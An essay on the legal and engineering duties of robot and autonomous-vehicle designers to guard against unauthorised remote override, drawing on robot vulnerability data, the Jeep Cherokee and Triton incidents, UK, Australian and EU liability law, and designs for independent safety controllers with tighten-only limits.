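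Strangers have no right to use these commands just because no login is required, but without a login the robot cannot distinguish the operator from anyone else. Protection then depends on the Wi-Fi password and the need to be nearby, both of which are weak barriers. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) had already described Wi-Fi credentials stored in an earlier version of the app. It also described a way to impersonate the operator's tablet and gain full control, over a protocol that the robot used on both Wi-Fi and mobile networks. INCIBE reported no solution in 2025 or in July 2026, and it recorded no exploitation of either set of flaws.

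### What a count of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Its first analysis covers data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of the 1,134 assessed records, or 79%, over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 required touching the hardware. The other 229 probably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine, such as an ordinary user account.

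Most of the records specific to robots (167 of 255) describe flaws that an outsider could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. However, a database of software flaws is bound to undercount overrides by insiders who misuse a valid permission or makers who use their own support accounts, because these overrides often exploit no flaw that could be catalogued.

The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may also have been fixed. Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who took over Unitree's G1 by Bluetooth, said the company had released new software that reportedly blocks his method, but he had not checked it. A cautious cataloguer might leave such a case unconfirmed. The group also judged that 81 of the robot records could have serious effects on physical safety, and stresses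 that this is its own analysis.

The database records disclosed flaws rather than attacks, so it does not measure how often anyone exploits them. Its contents also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine. Each record counts once, whether the flaw affects a prototype or 11,000 mowers, so the database does not show what share of robots in use are vulnerable. The security firm VicOne, which has a commercial interest in the subject, helped to build the database.

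Attackers have targeted physical equipment. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. More recently, somebody changed the refrigeration settings at European supermarkets and spoiled the food. Doyle, in *Unpatched Danfoss AK-SM Flaw CVE-2026-129713 Added to CISA KEV*, reported that CISA then added four flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. One of them, which had no patch, let outsiders run their own code on some controllers without logging in.

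### Owners who alter their own machines

A mower's owner might turn off its obstacle detection in the app because the mower keeps stopping for tall grass. The owner is using their own login and their own mower, but the neighbour's child, who sometimes runs across the lawn after a ball, has not agreed to the risk.

This override could be classed as authorised but dangerous. "Unauthorised" would then refer only to access, and other rules, such as the law of negligence, would deal with the danger. It could instead be classed as unauthorised, on the ground that only someone who holds a right can grant it, and owning a mower gives nobody a right to endanger a child. But that argument is too broad, because it would also cover the technician who drives vehicle 14 to the workshop with its scanner muted. That too adds a little to the risk for colleagues in the aisle, who haven't agreed to it.

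It seems better to treat ownership as a limited right. Owners may change functions that mainly affect themselves and their property, but they may weaken a function that protects other people only if another safeguard replaces it, such as a very low speed and a person watching. An owner who lives alone and runs a mower on a fenced lawn may change more than one whose lawn is beside a footpath, though the mower's software cannot easily detect which lawn it is on. In the warehouse, the owner is an employer and the people at risk are its staff, who may not feel free to object.

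A designer who responds by locking owners out of everything will cause a different problem. Yarbo's owners could not remove a hidden login because the robot kept restoring it. Yarbo said the software that replaced deleted files was a reliability measure, meant to protect critical files from accidental deletion. That would be a sensible way to protect the code that detects people, such as the neighbour's child, but restoring a remote login made nobody in the garden safer. Locks on the whole machine would also hinder people like tokay0, who found the Shark flaw by analysing the access rights of a vacuum he had bought.

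A designer can do little to stop an owner from removing a vehicle's scanner with a screwdriver, but the designer does decide whether the owner can disable the scanners on forty vehicles at once from the console.

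## Why the designer owes a duty and where it ends

The people who walk the warehouse aisles have no contract with the firm that designed the vehicle. If the firm owes them protection from unauthorised operators, that duty must arise from what it did when it built the vehicle's remote connection.

### The argument

The case for a duty has five premises.

1. Remote administrative access creates a risk that people near the system would not otherwise face.
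2. A designer can foresee that somebody will abuse the access.
3. The designer can reduce the risk more cheaply and thoroughly than anyone who handles the system later.
4. Reasonable measures for reducing it exist.
5. Anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to other people, and is better placed than others to reduce it by reasonable measures, owes those people the measures.

It follows that the designer owes reasonable measures against unauthorised override to everyone the system can injure.

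The last premise is moral, and most people already accept it elsewhere. Someone who digs a trench across a footpath has to fence it. Being able to help easily is not enough to create this duty. A security firm might find the flaw in the vehicle's console in an afternoon, but it owes the warehouse staff no such duty because it did not put the console there. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, relies on a similar idea in its approach to AI, that those who create risks are best placed to control them.

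The vehicle may well be safer overall with the connection, which also carries the updates that repair faults. That is a reason to have a connection, but it doesn't excuse designing it carelessly, because the updates would arrive just as well if each vehicle had its own password.

### The criminal's share of the blame

Many people would say that if an intruder deliberately shortens the vehicle's detection distance, only the intruder is responsible for the harm, just as they would not blame a knife manufacturer for a stabbing.

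However, a kitchen knife has to be sharp to be useful, whereas a vehicle can move pallets without a password that gives access to the whole fleet. The intruder and the designer can also both be to blame. If a hotel fits the same lock to every room, a guest who robs the room next door is fully guilty, but the hotel still has to answer to the victim. The lock is there to keep thieves out, so the arrival of a thief can't cancel the hotel's duty.

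The designer only has to foresee the kind of abuse, not who will do it or how, so the duty can apply even if nobody has attacked a vehicle like this one before. After the Triton attack on safety controllers in 2017 and MiR's warnings about default passwords in 2021, it would be hard to call a shared password an unforeseeable danger. An attack that breaks an encryption method all experts trusted would more plausibly be unforeseeable.

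### The operator's passwords

Operators choose their own passwords, decide who gets an account and know which aisles are busy, so they are better placed than the designer to handle those matters. A warehouse operator that writes its password on a whiteboard is at fault.

The designer decides whether the vehicle leaves the factory with a default password, whether it will move before somebody changes that password, and how much damage someone with the password can do. Yarbo owners could not change their default passwords. Cost is another reason to place the duty on the designer. Suppose 500 warehouses use the vehicle, and the designer can build in a minimum detection distance for a single payment of 40,000 euros. If each warehouse had to buy equivalent protection for 2,000 euros, the total would be a million euros. If one warehouse in ten never bought it, 50 would stay unprotected.

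These figures are invented, but the Australian Safety and Compensation Council's *Guidance on the Principles of Safe Design for Work* (2006) makes the same general point, that removing a hazard at the design stage is often cheaper and more practical than changing things later. It cites a study in which design definitely or probably contributed to 77 of 210 workplace deaths (37%). That study used data from 1997 to 2002 and covered machinery in general, so it is evidence that design matters but provides little evidence about network attacks.

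The guidance also notes that the costs of unsafe design fall mostly on those who buy and use the product, which gives them the stronger incentive to want it safe. So the designer, who is best able to remove the hazard, has less reason to do it. A duty gives the designer a reason to spend the 40,000 euros. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity* describes the same pattern in software. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee found that developers face no penalty for releasing products with exploitable flaws and need not bear the cost of the attacks that follow, and it wants the law to make them liable for avoidable vulnerabilities.

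### No system is perfectly secure

The argument is only for a duty to take reasonable measures against unauthorised override. A determined attacker with enough time can get into almost any system, so no designer could meet a duty to prevent every override. Lawyers have a fairly developed way of deciding which measures are reasonable.

Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025) is a template for workplace safety law that most Australian states and territories have enacted with some changes. It requires a duty holder to eliminate risks so far as is "reasonably practicable", and to minimise those it cannot eliminate. What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the duty holder knows or ought to know, and which remedies are available and suitable. Cost is considered last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

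Suppose that without a built-in minimum detection distance, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an intruder's change will kill somebody, or about 1% over ten years. If a death is valued at $5 million, the expected loss over that period is $50,000. If the minimum cost $40,000 to install, the designer would clearly have to install it. At $80,000, it would cost more than the expected loss, but not grossly more, so the designer would probably still have to install it. At $5 million, a hundred times the expected loss, the designer could refuse.

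The bill sets no ratio and does not require anyone to put a price on a life. The least reliable number in the calculation is the 1 in 1,000, and a designer who wanted to avoid the expense could pick a smaller one, so it helps that some measures work whatever the chance of a break-in. A minimum detection distance, for example, limits what intruders can do once they are in, though it doesn't keep them out.

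### Repair and competition

A maker could try to prevent unauthorised overrides by locking every setting so that only its own technicians can change it. A warehouse using its vehicles would then have to buy repairs at the maker's price, and independent workshops would lose the trade. A vehicle with a misaligned scanner might sit idle for a week until a technician came or, worse, keep running. A maker that profits from repairs also has a motive to call every setting a safety setting.

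This is a good objection to locks that depend on who is asking, but for many settings the designer can have the system check the new value instead. The console's check on stopping distance, for instance, would reject an unsafe value from the maker's technician and accept a safe one from an independent mechanic. After replacing a scanner, the mechanic could run a test that requires the vehicle to stop for a dummy leg before it can drive at full speed again.

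Some conflict remains when a mechanic wants to replace the safety software itself. Checking values isn't enough in that case, so the designer probably has to accept only software from a known source, which somewhat reduces competition.

### Workplace law in Britain and Australia

Section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe whenever a person at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it, and carry out whatever testing this requires. Designers and manufacturers must also do the research needed to discover and reduce risks. These duties do not cover risks that nobody could reasonably foresee or matters outside the person's control.

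The 1974 Act does not mention AI, but the government has confirmed in a written parliamentary answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software. The government was asked separately about software that moves physical things, software that designs articles and software that supports human decisions, and did not distinguish between them in its answer. It also explained that the Act specifies no tests, so the designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier has to develop tests good enough to show that the product is safe.

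A court need not agree with a minister's reading. Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers* (2018) defines an article for use at work as plant, such as machinery or equipment, or a component intended for plant. The detection software in the warehouse vehicle fits that definition easily, but a chatbot that the warehouse uses through a browser fits it less well.

HSE explains that section 6 applies only where no more specific product safety law does, and that most new machinery comes under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations instead. The maker of a new vehicle would therefore look mainly to those regulations. Section 6 matters more when a dealer resells an old vehicle or a firm hires one out.

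Section 22 of Australia's model law places a separate duty on designers. A business that designs plant for workplaces must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the design is without risks to the health and safety of people who use the plant or are exposed to it in the vicinity. There may be a gap, because much of the section refers to use "for a purpose for which it was designed", and vehicles are not designed for intruders to drive into people. But a packer in the aisle is exposed to the vehicle whoever is sending it commands, so the section seems to cover the packer.

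Under the model law, a designer who fails in the duty commits an offence even if nobody is hurt. The offence is more serious if the failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. An individual who exposes someone to that risk through gross negligence or recklessness can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Compensation in the European Union

Injured people in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on product liability, requires manufacturers to pay for death, injury and certain other damage caused by a defective product. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that date one day earlier than the original wording, which would have left products first sold on 9 December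 under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the directive, add that a vulnerability can make a product defective.

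Under the directive, if an intruder exploits a vulnerability and the vehicle injures a packer, the court may not reduce the maker's liability because of the intruder's part in the injury. The court may reduce liability if the injured person was negligent, for instance by not installing an update. That could affect a robot mower's owner who is injured, but packers don't install updates, and the directive doesn't count their employer's neglect against them.

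Makers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can still send updates has control for this purpose, so its ability to repair the vehicle remotely prolongs its liability. According to the recitals, however, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, and a maker is not liable for the lack of an update that the owner failed to install.

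The second concession probably covers less than it seems to. If the vehicle left the factory with a password shared by the whole fleet, the defect existed on the day of sale, so the maker can't argue that it arose later, whatever the owner did with the update.

An injured packer would struggle to prove what happened inside the vehicle's software. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the recitals, this applies to products that lack the logging the law requires.

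The argument for a duty supports only reasonable measures, but under liability without fault, a maker that took all of them may still have to pay. Its main remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This stricter liability is usually justified more by who can bear the loss. In Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that manufacturers can absorb losses better than individual consumers, through insurance or slightly higher prices.

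The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, though Northern Ireland has to implement it, as Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) explains. British law still depends on a 1987 Act. As part of its *Product liability* project, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on extending that Act to software and AI systems, and it expects to make its final recommendations late that year.

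### The Jeep Cherokee and the owners' lawsuit

In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the experiment, was driving it on a highway. They reached the car's controls through Uconnect, its entertainment and navigation system, which the supplier Harman had designed.

Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and offered a free software update. According to Justia's summary of the later court case, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), federal regulators determined that the update had removed the vulnerability, and nobody hacked any other vehicle.

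Brian Flynn and other owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) counted more than 220,000 people in the three classes they represented. Since no owner had suffered an attack, they argued that they would not have paid as much for the cars if they had known about the flaw. Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Beats Drivers’ Appeal in Jeep-Hacking Class Action* (2022) put the alleged overpayment at thousands of dollars each.

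US federal courts hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury, a requirement known as standing. An allegation is enough at the start of a case, but later the plaintiff needs evidence. The owners had the chance to gather it but produced none. The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2022. A similar suit against Toyota had already failed. Proskauer's *Jeep Drivers’ Claims Come to a Screeching Halt* notes that neither group of owners pointed to market effects such as falling resale values.

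The courts in *Flynn* never decided whether the Jeep's design was defective, so the case doesn't establish that Fiat Chrysler owed its customers nothing. A driver whom an attacker had steered into a ditch could easily have shown an injury. The case does suggest that lawsuits do little to enforce the duty before somebody gets hurt. For the Jeep, the recall enforced it instead. Owners would probably have done no better under the new EU directive, which doesn't compensate for the defective product itself or for purely financial loss.

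### Dividing the duty

Suppose a stranger logs in to the warehouse vehicle with its factory password and shortens the detection distance, and the vehicle hits a packer. The designer shipped every vehicle with that password. The integrator put the console on the public internet and never mentioned the password. The warehouse company ran the vehicle for two years without changing the password.

Under Australia's model law, the designer, the integrator and the warehouse company may all be at fault. Several parties can hold duties over the same matter, and each must act to the extent that it can influence and control that matter. The designer could have left out the default password, the integrator must commission the vehicle so that it is safe, and the warehouse company must give its staff safe equipment. Under Safe Work Australia's text, nobody can transfer a duty. If a contract purports to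 remove a party's control, that party must still act to the extent of the control it would have had without the contract. A designer therefore can't avoid its duty by having customers sign that they are responsible for security.

British law is more flexible because a customer can promise in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe, which relieves the designer of its duty as far as is reasonable. If the integrator had undertaken to replace the password and keep the console off the internet, the designer's share of the responsibility might have been considerably smaller.

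MiR advised integrators in writing to consider changing two insecure defaults. Although this advice is not a promise by the integrators, a British court would have to take it into account, because the Act requires it to consider any relevant information or advice that the designer provided. In the EU such advice would count for less, because the recitals to the product liability directive do not accept that warnings can make an otherwise defective product safe. A designer who can fix a default at the factory should therefore not rely on advice in the manual.

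Under the directive, the packer could claim full compensation from either the vehicle's maker or the manufacturer of a defective component, and leave them to divide the cost. The warehouse company didn't make the vehicle, so a claim against it would depend on other law, such as negligence.

Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement* describes a draft statement on English law that predicts negligence cases over AI will be rare in commercial settings, because contracts between businesses usually settle who pays. The packer, however, has signed no such contract. The draft also treats AI systems as having no legal personality, so if the vehicle's own software had shortened the distance, any liability would still have to fall on a person or company.

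Parties can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand who does what. Matheson advises medical product companies to ask who may alter any digital part that safety depends on, who monitors how well that part works, and whose job it is to step in if something goes wrong. The same questions would suit the warehouse vehicle. Asking them about its console, which was on the public internet, might have exposed the problem in time to prevent the accident.

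### When somebody modifies the system

Under the EU directive, an operator or anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. Where product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, as EU machinery law does, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

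If the warehouse company replaced the maker's software for detecting people with a model it had trained itself, it would probably meet both. It would then be liable for the new model as a manufacturer, but not for a defect in a part that the change did not affect.

By contrast, a manager who uses the console to shorten the detection distance to 2 metres is choosing a value the maker offered, so the maker's risk assessment ought to have covered it. The maker probably can't avoid responsibility by showing that its assessment never considered 2 metres, because the directive treats modifications that the maker authorises or consents to as within its control, and building a console that accepts the value looks very much like consent. Designers should therefore make the console reject any setting they don't want to be responsible for.

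The same reasoning applies to products that modify themselves. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the vehicle learns to pass closer to people, the manufacturer can't treat the new behaviour as somebody else's modification.

In Britain, too, a firm that substantially modifies existing machinery takes on duties under the machinery regulations. In Australia, anyone who changes a product's design takes on duties for it, and Safe Work Australia advises those involved to review the changed design and check that it meets safety standards. Using a machine in a new place can also create new risks, so an operator who moves the vehicle from a warehouse to a hospital corridor ought to do the same review even if no settings change.

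### After the sale, and after the maker closes

Section 6 of the British Act requires designers and suppliers to send their customers revised information when they learn of something that creates a serious risk. The section sets no end date for this. It doesn't require them to repair what they have already sold, so a designer could perhaps meet this part of the duty by sending a letter and leaving the flaw unrepaired.

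Under the EU directive, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product first reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. For a vehicle that the maker sells in January 2027, the ten-year period will therefore end in January 2037. Equipment like this often lasts longer, so the vehicle could still be carrying pallets in 2042. Routine updates don't restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

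A maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so it could end that control by giving up the ability to send them, and would then have a defence against defects that arise afterwards. This is a poor incentive because it could reward makers for abandoning old fleets, but it may be a weak one. Many vulnerabilities are already in the software at sale and are discovered only years later, so the defect existed while the maker was still in control. The maker could then argue only that nobody could have discovered the flaw, and under the recitals that depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the maker's own staff knew.

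If the maker no longer exists, an injured person may have nobody to claim from. For makers based outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer liable. If the liable firms are insolvent or have closed, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to. In Britain, Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the Law Commission wants to widen the range of possible defendants so that claimants still have a remedy when the producer is gone.

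Compensation doesn't secure vehicles that are still running after the maker closes. Nobody sends them updates, and a former employee with a copy of the support credentials may still be able to reach the whole fleet. A closed company can't fix these problems, so the designer has to address them beforehand. The vehicle should remain safe without the maker's servers, and the recitals already state that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection. The operator needs a way to switch off the maker's access at the vehicle itself, and the maker should revoke its support credentials before the last engineer leaves. After that, only the warehouse company has any control over the vehicle, and it has to disconnect the vehicle if it cannot secure the connection.

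## Safety functions that a remote user cannot switch off

A warehouse that must disconnect its vehicles to keep people safe depends on someone noticing the danger in time. The designer can reduce that dependence by giving the remote connection no path to the parts that stop the vehicle. An intruder who took over the console could then send the vehicle to the wrong aisle but not switch off the function that stops it for people.

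Engineers call a safety function independent when no single failure or stolen credential can defeat both it and the ordinary controls. Hard limits are bounds that the remote channel cannot change.

### A separate controller

The first step in making the warehouse vehicle's safety functions independent is a separate safety controller. It reads the laser scanner and its own wheel sensors, and it can cut power to the motors. Springs apply the brakes whenever the power goes off. The console, the AI software and the ordinary controller can all send movement commands, but the motors turn only while the safety controller supplies them with power.

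The warehouse operator still wants to know why a vehicle has stopped, so the safety controller has to send data out. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends doing this through a unidirectional gateway, which has only a transmitter on the safety side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise industrial plants to push data out to an AI system without giving the system permanent access to their networks.

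A separate safety controller does not prevent override by itself. MiR's robots had one, but on the older robots anyone who had reached the internal network could open it with a default password. The designer therefore has to list everything the two controllers share, such as a battery, a wheel sensor, a maintenance laptop or an administrator's account. A shared battery is fairly harmless because the vehicle stops when it runs out, but a shared wheel sensor is dangerous because one wrong reading gives both controllers wrong data.

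### Limits that remote users can only tighten

The safety controller can apply a simple rule to the speed limit:

v_eff = min(v_remote, v_hard)

Here v_remote is the limit sent from the console, v_hard is the limit in the safety controller's own memory, and v_eff is the limit that applies. If v_hard is 1.7 metres per second, a remote request for 1.2 gives 1.2, and a request for 3 gives 1.7. The rule applies equally whether the request comes from a thief with a password, a careless manager or a misguided AI agent.

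The formula lets negative numbers through. The smaller of −5 and 1.7 is −5, so if the software treats negative speeds as reverse, the vehicle would back up at 5 metres per second. The safety controller should reject negative and missing values and limit reverse speed separately.

The safety controller also has to measure the vehicle's actual speed. If the formula ran only in the ordinary controller, anyone who replaced that controller's software would remove the limit. Suppose the safety controller cuts motor power whenever the wheels exceed 1.8 metres per second. The vehicle needs 1.98 metres to stop from that speed, just under the shortest accepted detection distance of 2 metres. A careful engineer would set the cut-off lower, because a vehicle that is still accelerating gains speed during its reaction time.

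A larger detection distance is safer, so the controller uses the larger of the remote value and its own. Some settings have no safer direction. For example, harder braking shortens a forklift's stopping distance but can throw a pallet off the forks. The designer should fix such settings at one value or allow only a few values that engineers have tested.

Tightening safety limits remotely can also do harm. An intruder who sets every speed limit to zero stops work in the warehouse and might demand money to release it. A vehicle that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it, so staff need a way to move it by hand. A detection distance of 10 metres would make the vehicle stop so often that people would look for ways to defeat the scanner. Still, staff on site can usually undo this sort of harm, unlike an injury.

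### Checking speed and distance on the vehicle

Fixed limits of 1.7 metres per second and 2 metres are crude. The operator of a warehouse with long, clear aisles might reasonably want 2 metres per second with a 3-metre detection distance. But if the designer raises v_hard to 2 to allow this, a user can again set a 2-metre distance, which is too short at that speed.

The console's stopping-distance check catches this for honest users, but an intruder may bypass the console and send values directly, so the safety controller has to run the same check. Both values should arrive in one message and take effect together.

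The controller must also take the reaction time and braking rate from its own memory. If the message could supply them, an intruder could request 3 metres per second with a 3-metre distance and enter a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared. The controller would calculate a stopping distance of 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 metres and accept the request, but the vehicle actually brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and needs 4.5 metres to stop.

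The braking rate in memory can also be wrong. If a wet floor cuts it to 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs about 2.3 metres to stop from 1.7 metres per second, which is longer than a 2-metre detection distance. The safety controller can measure the braking rate at every stop and lower the speed limit when the rate falls. Someone at the vehicle can restore the old limit when the floor is dry.

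This check protects only a person who stands still. To protect somebody walking towards the vehicle at 1 metre per second, it has to add the distance that person covers before the vehicle stops. With the vehicle moving at 2 metres per second, the total is 4.17 metres, so a warehouse that wants that speed would need a detection distance longer than 3 metres.

### Stopping and restarting

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the stop device, and this reset must not start the machine. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, advice from a maker of safety equipment, interprets the standard as requiring someone to remove the hazard and then reset the stop at the device that triggered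 it, which rules out a reset from a central control room.

A warehouse vehicle can accept a stop command from anywhere, as long as only a person beside it can cancel an emergency stop. A packer may have pressed the stop button because a colleague's foot is under the vehicle, which a user at the console cannot see. The designer can wire the button so that only twisting it by hand closes the circuit again and software cannot close it. On the Yarbo mowers, by the researcher's account, a remote command could clear the emergency stop.

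Someone at the button may not see the whole danger zone either, for example if a tall pallet hides the far side of the vehicle. Pilz suggests additional reset devices where the view is incomplete. Remote starts raise the same problem. The European Union's machinery regulation requires that an operator at each control position can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to get away. A remote user who sees only a map can't check the floor, so the vehicle's scanner needs to block the start when somebody is in the danger zone.

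### Losing the connection

Under the same regulation, a failed wireless control connection must not create a hazard. If the vehicle was driving itself when the connection failed, with its scanner and safety controller working on board, it can finish its trip without the cloud. If a technician was steering it by video, it has to stop.

To do this, the designer can have the technician's console send a short signal every 0.1 seconds and have the vehicle brake if none arrives for 0.3 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. On the Vision 60 robot, an attacker could disconnect the operator and block the stop command. With this rule, the disconnection would stop the robot unless the attacker could also forge the signal, so the console has to protect the signal cryptographically.

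A safety limit must not loosen when the connection is lost. Suppose a supervisor remotely lowers a vehicle's speed limit to 0.5 metres per second because of an oil spill. If the vehicle returned to its normal limit whenever it lost the network, a thick wall that blocked the signal could undo the supervisor's change, and so could anyone with a radio jammer. The vehicle should keep the lower limit until it receives a valid instruction to restore the normal one.

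If AI software plans the routes, the designer also needs to decide what replaces it when it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. The warehouse vehicle could follow a fixed route along the main aisle, or wait.

### The Triton attack

Engineers sometimes have to replace the safety controller's program. A physical key switch can restrict this to people at the machine. In one position the controller accepts new programs, and in the other it only runs the program it has. A remote intruder can't turn the key, but the protection fails if staff leave it in the position that accepts new programs.

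In 2017, malware known as Triton targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which E&E News identified as Petro Rabigh. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon, were there to shut the process down when conditions became dangerous. The U.S. government has attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced an indictment in 2022 alleging that the intruders designed the malware to make the safety system work unsafely while it appeared normal.

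The intruders entered through the office network. According to *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019), an account from the security firm that handled the response, the intruders spent almost a year in the plant's networks before reaching the workstation from which engineers programmed the safety controllers. They also had access to the ordinary control system but did not use it to interfere with the process.

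Julian Gutmanis, one of the first investigators, said in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the plant's security looked sound on paper, but the zone between the office and plant networks was badly configured. The same attackers had gained access to both the ordinary controls and the safety controllers, even though these were separate devices.

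According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, the malware could install itself only while the controller's key was in the "PROGRAM" position. E&E News reported that the intruders compromised at least six controllers and could overwrite only those left in that position. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the official analysis of the malware, found that a compromised controller accepted commands from the intruders whatever the key's position, so turning the key back afterwards would not have shut the intruders out.

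The safety controllers prevented harm by shutting the plant down. The FBI explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected. According to NSFOCUS's *ICS Information Security Assurance Framework 8*, the shutdown came when a check found that the application code on the controllers' redundant processors did not match. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) credit the controllers' internal security mechanisms for the safe outcome in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*.

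These explanations are compatible. The designers had built the controllers to stop the process when something was wrong inside them, and the intruders' mistake triggered the stop. The case is good evidence for that design rule, but it doesn't show that the controllers would have caught better malware. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton can do what its makers intended.

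The plant had a warning in June 2017, when a safety controller shut down part of the site. Schneider tested the equipment and found no fault. Gutmanis considered that investigation insufficient, and it left the intruders undetected until the August shutdown. Schneider replied in Dark Reading that the customer had not suspected an attack, and that disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so nobody could tell from them whether an attack had caused the failure.

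A safety controller should record the reason for each stop in memory that survives a power cut, and ideally keep a copy of what it was running. Staff should treat an unexplained safety stop as a possible attack or fault.

ICS-CERT repeats Schneider's advice to customers to lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave them in "PROGRAM", and configure an alarm for when someone does. The plant's staff neglected the key, but a designer can ship the alarm already switched on. On the warehouse vehicle, the designer can also make the programming position cut power to the motors, so that staff have to turn the key back before the vehicle can move. This may not work in a refinery, where the process may have to keep running while engineers work on a controller. In either case, turning the key out of the programming position should physically disconnect the circuit that writes to the controller's memory,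 so that no program already on the controller can ignore the key.

### What shared credentials do to independence

The Tricon controllers had security features, but CISA concluded that they would not have been an effective defence. One feature restricted access by network address, but the intruders controlled the engineers' workstation, which had a permitted address. Later models accept only programs with a valid digital signature, but the certificates for signing were stored on the same workstation, so anyone who controlled it could sign a malicious program.

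While trying to recover, the plant repeated the pattern by adding a login check that relied on contact lists the intruders could already edit. E&E News reported that the plant's security team changed the passwords and required a code sent by text message at each login. The intruders, who were still in the corporate network, changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and received the codes themselves.

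A safety controller adds much less protection if it can fail from the same cause as the ordinary controller. Suppose each controller fails to block a dangerous command with probability 0.01. If their failures are unrelated, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If instead 10% of each controller's failures come from a cause that affects both at once, that cause makes both fail with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 for each controller, coincide by chance with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the probability when failures are unrelated.

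| Share of failures common to both layers | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| All | 0.01 |

Improving each layer separately helps less than a designer might expect. If both become ten times more reliable but still share 10% of their failures, the probability that both fail is about 0.0001, the same as for the original layers if they had no common failures.

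If both controllers use the same password, the safety controller adds almost no protection against anyone who has it, which puts the vehicle close to the last row of the table. The figures only illustrate dependence between the layers, because attackers, unlike random faults, look for whatever the layers share and can try again after failing.

Separate credentials are therefore the minimum, and different people should hold them on different computers. If a support technician keeps both passwords in one file, anyone who steals that file can get into both layers. It is better still if the safety controller has no remote credential, because then there is none to steal. The forty vehicles should not share a password either, since one stolen password would then work on all of them.

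### When the limits themselves need to change

Some hard limits will turn out to be wrong. Suppose the maker learns that worn tyres lengthen braking distances and wants to lower the speed limit on every vehicle that night. The tighten-only rule allows this remotely. Raising a limit or fixing a flaw in the safety controller's program is harder.

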